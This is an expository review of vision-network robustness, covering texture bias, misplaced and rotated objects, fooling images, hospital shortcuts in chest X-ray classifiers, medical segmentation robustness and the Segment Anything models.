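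Doshi and colleagues also compared two transformers of the same type and size (ViT-B/16) with similar accuracy on ImageNet. The one trained on category labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, scored 61.1%, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers limited attention in the middle layers to neighbouring patches. Attention allows a network to compare distant parts of an image, but the low score of the transformer trained on category labels shows that a network can have attention without learning to use it this way.

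On the conflict images, vision-language models choose shape more often than older CNNs but less often than people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when the models answered multiple-choice questions. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move the figure between 49% and 72%, so the preference depends partly on how a model uses the visual information, not only on its image encoder. These models were of the GPT-4V generation, and the figures don't describe current ones. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding guidance from language during training also shifts image encoders towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds more shape-based answers from generative models than from traditional CNNs, with large differences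 between objects. Both papers used conflict images, so the objections to such images also apply to the size of these effects.

The evidence shows that texture bias varies with training and is not a fixed property of convolution. Depending on its training, a ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 22% or 81%, and it can keep 28% or 62% of its accuracy when the tiles are shuffled. ConvNeXtV2, also convolutional, did about as well as ViT on the shuffled pictures. Architecture still matters, because no training could teach BagNet to use the arrangement of distant parts, and EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid.

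The best-supported claim is that CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training depend heavily on local structure, in pieces much smaller than the object. The evidence does not justify calling these pieces texture. They are not necessarily shortcuts either, since elephants do have wrinkled skin and flamingos do have beaks. But a network can recognise all of these pieces without detecting whether they are arranged as an animal.

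## Objects out of place and patterns with no object in them

A detector that finds a chair, a cup and a book in a photograph of a living room may have represented the room, or it may only have learned which things usually appear together. Ordinary photographs can't distinguish these possibilities because they show objects in their usual places, such as chairs in living rooms and cows in meadows. To test this, researchers have moved objects to places where they don't belong, turned them upside down, and generated patterns that contain no object.

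### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a photograph of a living room. They ran an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. As they moved the elephant around the room, the detector missed it at several positions and labelled it "chair" at another. The results for other objects changed too, including some that the elephant did not overlap. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed one label from "chair" to "couch".

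To find out how common such changes are, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes with those for the original image:

$$S=\frac{\sum \text{overlaps of matched boxes}}{\max(n_{\text{new}}-1,\;n_{\text{old}})}$$

Here *n* is the number of boxes in each image, and the −1 allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the original image has four boxes. If the detector finds the elephant but loses one of the four, the score is 3/4. If it misses the elephant but keeps all four, the score is 1, so *S* measures only the effect on the rest of the scene.

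The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions, and at 4.5% when the pasted object overlapped none of the original boxes. With a strict threshold of 0.95, the figures were 53.7% and 9%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from positions where the pasted object covered part of something else, which can make recognition harder for people too. The smaller figures are more interesting because nothing in those images hid the objects whose boxes changed.

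Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that real photographs lack, and a detector may react to those edges rather than to the odd combination of objects. Copying an object to another place in the same photograph caused similar errors, so the effect does not require an unfamiliar combination of categories. In one case, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television a "remote".

### How a distant label can change

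A detector classifies a box from the feature maps inside it, and the box usually includes some background. The receptive fields of the units inside the box also extend beyond its edges, so pixels elsewhere in the picture can affect the label.

Rosenfeld and colleagues examined an image of a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the detector's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". The cat's pixels stayed the same throughout. This is only one image, and blanked or noisy surroundings are unnatural, but it shows that the detector had not separated the cat from its surroundings.

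The second explanation concerns a step after recognition. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. With invented scores, an elephant that covers part of a chair could have this effect:

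| Box | Overlaps too much with | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Couch | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Couch | Chair and book | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Book | Couch | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the change, the program keeps the chair, deletes the couch and keeps the book. Afterwards the couch has the highest score, so the program keeps it and deletes the chair and the book. The book disappears even though its score has not changed and the elephant is nowhere near it.

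In this example, boxes with different labels can compete. Many detectors compare only boxes with the same label, so there the chain can pass from one chair to another but not from a chair to a book. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested this mechanism without testing it, and thought that the mixing of features caused most of the errors.

### Animals at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when an animal sets it off. No photographer chooses the view, and the background at each location stays nearly the same. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 such pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained networks on ten locations and tested them on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The table gives the percentage of animals that the classifier, a CNN called Inception-v3, named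 wrongly:

| Input | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping halved the error at new locations but left it more than twice as high as at known ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. More pictures from the same places would not have closed the gap. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

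Finding the animals was much less sensitive to location than naming them. The detectors' average precision, which measures how well they find animals without false alarms, fell from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident box from each short series of pictures, it was about 85% at both. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed a remedy that follows from this, which is to find the animals with a general detector and then train a classifier for the new region on a small set of labelled pictures.

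The experiment establishes a distribution shift but does not isolate its cause, because a new location changes the lighting, the camera and the distance to the animal as well as the background. Beery and colleagues also give an informal example that suggests the background matters. A commercial recognition service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture, but for a cow by the sea it returned "water" and "beach" and no animal. This is consistent with the service relying on grass, though a handful of photographs can't establish it.

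### Overturned buses and chairs on their backs

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3 named 83% of the renderings correctly from common viewpoints, so it could often recognise objects without their usual surroundings. When the researchers chose rotations and positions at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

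The network would not necessarily misclassify 97% of vehicles on a street, because the random positions include objects so far away that they look small and poses that a bus takes only in an accident. A second measurement depends less on which positions were chosen. The researchers started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees.

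Training on unusual poses helped mostly with the objects in the training set. After AlexNet had trained on random poses of the 30 models, its error on new poses of those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other models from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, rather than how buses in general look when overturned. But 30 models is a small set, and the result doesn't rule out that training on thousands would work.

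Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used real objects instead. For *ObjectNet*, they asked 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app chose the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation at random, and showed the required pose as an animated box. It generally did not show a picture of the object, to avoid steering people towards a typical example. After manual checks, 50,000 photographs in 313 categories remained, and 113 of those categories are also in ImageNet.

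Barbu and colleagues report a drop of 40–45% in performance on the shared categories for six networks released between 2012 and 2018. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed large. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, which should have made them easier to recognise than ImageNet's. Training on some of the new photographs helped only a little, so an unfamiliar style of photography is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop. The range of random poses was limited because some objects are hard to balance on one corner.

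### Patterns that look like nothing

All these pictures contain an object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced pictures in which people could recognise no object, but which networks labelled with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each category.

In one version, the algorithm changed pixels individually, and the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 21.6%, but for 45 of the 1,000 categories the algorithm found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88.1%, about the same as for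 real photographs.

The patterns were related to their labels. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score a little. If AlexNet had required the parts to form a whole object, the extra copies should have lowered the score rather than raised it.

Why does such a pattern score as highly as a photograph? A classifier estimates the probability of each category *y* given the image *x*, which Bayes' rule relates to how probable the image itself is:

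$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose that "baseball" and "golf ball" are the only categories and are equally common, and that an ordinary photograph has a probability of 10⁻³ among pictures of baseballs and 10⁻⁵ among pictures of golf balls. A classifier using these probabilities would answer "baseball" with 99% confidence. For a pattern of red stitches, the two probabilities might be 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶. The pattern is a billion times rarer than the photograph among pictures of baseballs, yet the confidence rises to 99.99%.

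The familiarity of an image corresponds to *p*(*x*), and dividing by *p*(*x*) removes it from the result. A network with a softmax output learns *p*(*y* | *x*) directly, and training does not require it to compute *p*(*x*). More evidence of the same kind also keeps raising the network's confidence. If each patch of stitching adds 1 to the lead of "baseball" over "golf ball", two patches give 88% confidence in "baseball", four give 98% and ten give 99.995%, although no real baseball looks like that.

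The confidence score gives some warning of errors. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, the typical confidence was 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones. But a low score mainly indicates that the network has divided its confidence among several categories, and a strange picture doesn't always make it do that.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach networks to reject these patterns by adding them to the training set as a separate category. For handwritten digits this didn't help even after 15 rounds, because the algorithm found new patterns each time. For ImageNet, the median confidence that the algorithm could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network had learned to detect the drawing method, which is easier than detecting that a picture shows nothing. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same method into the new category.

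### Which weaknesses have narrowed

The ObjectNet gap has shrunk most clearly. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares five image encoders, the parts of vision-language models that process the picture. They scored 73.0% to 82.2% on ObjectNet and 80.4% to 84.3% on ImageNet. Each encoder's two scores differed by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

Part of this improvement may come from the test. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes the commonly reported version of ObjectNet as reduced and biased, and adds results for all the categories. The task is also easier if an encoder chooses only among the 113 categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, rather than among all 1,000 in ImageNet. These encoders also learned from far larger collections of pictures, which probably contain more chairs on their backs. The figures are still good evidence that random rooms and angles no longer cause a collapse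 in accuracy.

Results for unusual poses vary more between models. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed rendered objects without a background to people and networks, who chose between the correct name and a wrong one. The wrong name came from the guesses of another network, EfficientNet. Guessing would give 50%:

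| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones EfficientNet had got wrong, which put other networks at a disadvantage. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five vision networks averaged 80%, still well below the score of people with unlimited time. Gemini's result shows that a trained model can cope with these poses, but Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to explain why.

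People also needed time, and with only 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the vision networks, though they got different pictures wrong. For example, all five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", while most people recognised it even at that speed. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on the stretcher's legs, while people relied on its overall structure. They also suggest that extra time lets signals pass back and forth between the brain's visual areas, which can't happen in a single pass through a network.

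Newer models do better on many visual tasks but still lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar versions of 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and matching 3D views, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models weren't trained on the puzzles for this test, so accuracy may have fallen because the unfamiliar versions are harder. The puzzles also test spatial reasoning more than the naming of objects.

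Detectors still miss objects in odd places. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to photographs of streets, then tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. One of them, Grounding DINO, repeatedly missed a robot in certain parts of the road and found it in others. The object's location mattered more than what it was. The robot was equally out of place everywhere on the road, so its strangeness can't fully explain the misses.

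The shift between regions remains an open research problem for camera traps. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a method for handling it and tests the method on Beery and colleagues' pictures and on pictures from the African savanna.

It is less clear whether newer models still have the weakness behind the fooling images. The closest recent work is on vision-language models that report objects absent from ordinary photographs. *DASH* (2025) searches for such photographs automatically and uses an object detector to discard those that do contain the object. Its manual check found that the detector missed plush mice and coloured eggs, so the search could count a correct answer as an error. *DASH* also found photographs in POPE, a common benchmark for this problem, that are labelled as lacking an object they plainly contain. Such tests may therefore overstate error rates. They also provide little evidence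 about evolved patterns, which researchers would have to generate again for each new model.

### The dispute about meaning

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued, in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* and elsewhere, that a system can label everything in a scene correctly without understanding it. People who look at a scene use their knowledge of how objects and other people behave to predict what will happen next and to imagine what would happen if something were different. On her view, a system without such expectations doesn't understand the scene.

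Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) make the narrower, more testable criticism that the networks they reviewed remained largely tied to the incoming image, even when they labelled objects as well as people did. People group parts into objects, fill in what is hidden and track objects over time.

The evidence in the networks' favour comes from what researchers have found inside them. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced network dissection, which compares single units with human concepts. They ran a network on a large set of images that had masks for objects, parts and materials. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its response was in its top 0.5%, and computed the IoU of these regions with each concept's masks over the whole set. They counted an IoU above 0.04 as a match. Networks trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, contained units that matched lamps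 and other objects, although there was no training label for lamps.

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold, which two masks of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels. A unit is unlikely to reach it by chance, since most pictures in the set contain no lamp, but one that does may still respond to much besides lamps. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested this by switching off the few units that mattered most for recognising one kind of place, such as a ski resort. The network became much worse at recognising that place but hardly worse overall.

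In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described multimodal neurons in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These have no texture or outline in common, so the unit responded to something more abstract than the local patterns in the texture experiments. No one assigned the unit a concept, but the captions had already linked all three kinds of picture with similar words.

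The same study found that this ability creates a weakness. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. An object and its written name contributed to the same score, and the network failed to tell them apart.

The first question in the opening section was whether a system uses features that belong to the object. The networks' internal units are evidence that they do, especially where switching the units off has the expected effect. But the cat labelled "zebra" and the apple labelled "iPod" show that other features can still override these units. A network can therefore contain a unit for an object and fail to use it when the surroundings are misleading.

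As with panoptic labels, finding a unit for lamps and another for tables doesn't show whether the network represents how the two are arranged. Whether a detector finds the elephant doesn't show this either. A detector that represented the room perfectly might still give the elephant a low score because elephants are rare indoors, and one that represented no relations might find it at every position.

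Nearly all of these experiments scored networks on naming objects or drawing boxes around them, so they offer little evidence for either side about expectation and action. They show that good labels are no evidence that a network has the expectations Mitchell describes, but they don't show that it lacks them. A direct test would show a system the start of an unusual event, such as a bus tipping over on a bend, and compare its forecast with what happened next.

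## Chest X-rays: predicting the hospital instead of the disease

The camera-trap networks made more errors at new locations, but the experiment couldn't show how many of the extra errors were due to the background. Chest X-rays allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure how well a network recognises the hospital and how much this helps it predict the disease. Hospitals differ in their machines, image processing and the metal markers that technicians place beside patients to indicate left or right. They also differ in the share of their patients who have the disease, so anything that reveals the hospital can help predict the disease.

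### What knowing the hospital is worth

Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% show pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. A program that ignores the lungs and scores every image from A high and every image from B low would give high scores to 300 of the 320 images with pneumonia (94%) and low scores to 980 of the 1,680 without it (58%).

The usual measure of such a program is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the two shares:

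$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12\left(\frac{300}{320}+\frac{980}{1680}\right)\approx 0.76$$

If 16% of the images at each hospital showed pneumonia, each share would be 50% and the AUC would fall to 0.5. It would also be 0.5 in a test at hospital A alone, because every image there gets the same score.

A real network can combine the hospital with what it detects in the lungs. Suppose a shadow is five times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia in an image with that shadow is 68% at hospital A (odds of 5 × 0.30/0.70) and 9% at hospital B (odds of 5 × 0.02/0.98). Both probabilities are correct as long as the rates stay the same, and doctors also consider how common a disease is. But the AUC for the pooled images makes the network look better at reading lungs than it is, and its predictions go wrong if the rates change or if a third hospital's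 images resemble A's but its pneumonia rate is different.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, counting pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

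The table gives the AUC of a CNN called DenseNet-121 after training on one or both of the larger collections:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The highest figure, 0.931, is misleading because it comes from a test that pools patients from both hospital systems. That test also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other, and recognising the hospital helps with those comparisons. A rule that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test. Within each hospital system, the network trained on both collections did about as well as the one trained only on that system's X-rays.

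Most of the drop from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 at Indiana therefore comes from the inflated pooled score. At Indiana, the network did about as well as it did at Mount Sinai, and better than either network trained on one collection. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect of unequal rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided:

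| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every time, unequal rates raised the score on the pooled images and lowered it at Indiana. The increase is clear, but the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

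Another network, trained to name the hospital system, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers were a strong clue, but NIH could also be identified with at least 95% confidence from each of 36 of the 49 positions, on average, in the network's last feature map. Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of an X-ray carry traces of its origin, perhaps from image processing or compression. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a marker in one corner could influence all 49 positions, although its influence probably fades with distance. The theoretical receptive field of the last layer of DenseNet-121 is about 2,000 pixels wide, and the images were only 224 pixels wide.

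Developing a network for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

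### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

In many early COVID-19 datasets, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative ones came from the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

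The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks lost as much, so network size was not the cause. Because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, some patients labelled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from one region, had a similar drop in performance on images from the original sources.

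To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps (also called saliency maps), which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel *i* the value

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here *x* is the X-ray, *x'* is a random COVID-negative training image, *f* is the network's score and *α* is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images, measures how much the score changes when the pixel changes, multiplies this by the difference between the images at that pixel, and averages over many blends. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the network's score for *x* and its average score for the comparison images.

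Some maps highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites.

The researchers also translated images with a CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn negative X-rays into images that another network can't distinguish from positive ones, and a third network to do the reverse. Translating an image there and back must restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The translated lungs became cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. The translation also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave translated images the new label. This shows which differences between the sources a network could use, but not how much the classifiers relied on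 each.

Editing one feature at a time gives better evidence. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Few or none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that such features can dominate a prediction but not how often they do.

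The quality of the dataset matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### Why a map over the lungs is not enough

An attribution map shows where in an image a network found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. A map that highlights the lungs therefore doesn't prove that the network has recognised disease. If one hospital's software sharpens every image, it sharpens the lungs too, and a network could identify the hospital by measuring sharpness there. A perfectly accurate map would then highlight the lungs.

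In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Bassi and Attux's maps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but their experiments still showed bias from the databases. Cropping the picture to the lungs would remove markers and shoulders, but not differences in sharpness or contrast.

Maps can still help researchers find suspicious features and test them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. To show that a network recognises disease, a tester would have to change the signs of disease without changing the hospital's image processing, and then do the reverse.

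### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Testing at another hospital won't expose a shortcut that works there too, such as using a chest drain to identify a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

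Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall score didn't reveal this because 80% of the cases had a drain. The researchers didn't test the network on images with drains added or erased, so the comparison strongly suggests that the network used the drains but doesn't prove it.

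A network can learn to detect pneumothorax without relying on chest drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) left out all images with drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax for training. Both of its systems had an AUC above 0.94, but the patients were different from those behind the 0.77 figure, so the results aren't directly comparable.

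A good average can also hide poor results on a subgroup when no shortcut is involved. In another test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Finding such subgroups by hand takes doctors a lot of time, so the researchers also tried grouping images automatically by the network's internal features. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a group with few errors had chest drains, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. The same method did not clearly separate known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

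Patient records don't always help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the information developers have may not match the groups in which a system fails. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) instead grouped chest X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same size and share of positive cases, sometimes nearly twice as much. The images came from four collections, so the groups may partly reflect their source, but the AUC also differed between groups within a single collection.

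### Damaged images and a stable spleen

The larger tests of 2026 mostly concern brittleness. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 kinds of damage to images from eight types of imaging. Twelve were general, such as noise and blur, and 28 were specific to one type, such as streaks from metal in CT scans or scatter in X-rays.

They tested segmentation with 19 of the 40, on two medical versions of Segment Anything, and included no X-ray dataset. The average IoU fell by 0.025 when the developers had retrained all the weights, and by 0.048 when they had used LoRA, which uses less computation because it trains small additions to fixed weights. Vision-language models sometimes lost much more. MedGemma, a medical model, fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when tuned with LoRA to locate what a question described. Without that tuning, it lost only 3.1 percentage points on several kinds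 of medical questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model, lost 36.1 from a starting accuracy of 67.0%. Because the losses varied so much, a single figure for the robustness of medical AI would not be very useful.

In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) found much more stability. Segment Anything outlined the spleen in 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans, first unaltered and then with noise, blur, lower resolution or changes in contrast and brightness. Its average Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas, was 0.915 on the original slices and between 0.913 and 0.922 under the ten altered conditions. Blur slightly improved the score, probably by suppressing noise.

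However, the model received a box around the spleen, which Basu had computed from the true mask. Such a box contains much of the answer. If an organ were an ellipse that just fitted its box, filling in the whole box would give a Dice score of 0.88. The audit therefore didn't test whether the model, or a program that supplies its boxes, could find the spleen in a degraded image. It also left out slices without a spleen, where the correct answer is an empty mask. Even with boxes from the true masks, the same model averaged only 0.515 on brain tumours in MRI scans, so the spleen result doesn't extend to every task.

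More training data does not guarantee stability either. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) compared how much simulated scanner faults changed the internal representations of five networks. A network trained on 100,000 scans of many organs was the most stable overall, ahead of one trained on 5.24 million brain scans.

Passing these tests would not rule out a shortcut, because a metal marker remains visible under mild blur.

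### From stored images to patients

All these experiments used stored images. A network's performance can change even on a second set of images from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that the AUC of a COVID-19 network fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on such a set. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review from one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

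Zech and colleagues called for researchers to test networks prospectively at a variety of sites, by running them on new patients and measuring how they affect the accuracy of diagnosis. These trials can still mislead if researchers report only an average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a system on its overall score even though it fails in the group that matters most. Researchers testing a pneumothorax detector should therefore report results separately for patients without a chest drain, and include enough of these patients to give a precise figure.

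## Segment Anything: finding outlines and naming them

The chest X-ray networks went wrong because something other than the disease predicted the label. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), published in 2023 by Alexander Kirillov and colleagues at Meta, learned from masks without labels. A user clicks a point or draws a box, and SAM returns a mask of the object there without naming it. The third version, released in November 2025, also accepts a name as a prompt, so researchers can test outlining and naming separately.

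### A mask for a click

A large vision transformer first turns the picture into a grid of features. A small network encodes the click or box, and a mask decoder combines the two and gives every pixel a score. The pixels that score above zero form the mask, so the last step is still a threshold, but on a learned score instead of brightness.

A click rarely settles which object the user means. A click on a bicycle tyre may refer to the tyre or to the whole bicycle, and Marr objected to segmentation in general because of this kind of ambiguity. SAM returns three masks and estimates the IoU of each. In training, the program compares all three with the annotator's mask and corrects only the closest one. If it corrected all three, each would drift towards a compromise between tyre and bicycle that fits neither.

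Further clicks narrow the choice. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on 37 datasets. The original SAM's average IoU was 58.5% after one click, 77.0% after three and 82.1% after five.

No existing collection of masks was large enough to train SAM, so Meta used the model to help build one. At first, annotators clicked on objects in a browser and corrected the masks that an early version returned. Next, SAM filled in high-confidence masks, and the annotators added the objects it had missed. In the last stage, a program placed a 32-by-32 grid of points on each picture and ran SAM on every point. It kept the masks that had a high estimated IoU and hardly changed when the threshold moved a little. This produced about 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs.

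The annotators did not record what they had outlined, so SAM had no names to learn. SAM 2, released in 2024, follows an object through a video by storing features from earlier frames, but it also returns masks without names. To get a named mask from either version, a developer has to add another program, such as a detector that finds a dog and passes SAM a box around it.

### SAM 3 and the presence score

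SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a separate mask for every striped cat in the picture. Its image and text encoders were first trained on 5.4 billion pictures paired with text. Another network adjusts the image features to fit the phrase. The detector then uses 200 learned vectors, called object queries, each of which produces a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches the phrase.

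Deciding whether a picture contains a striped cat may require the whole picture, while tracing the cat requires detail in one place. Carion and colleagues therefore added a separate presence score, which all the queries share:

$$p(\text{query matches})=p(\text{phrase present})\times p(\text{query matches}\mid\text{phrase present})$$

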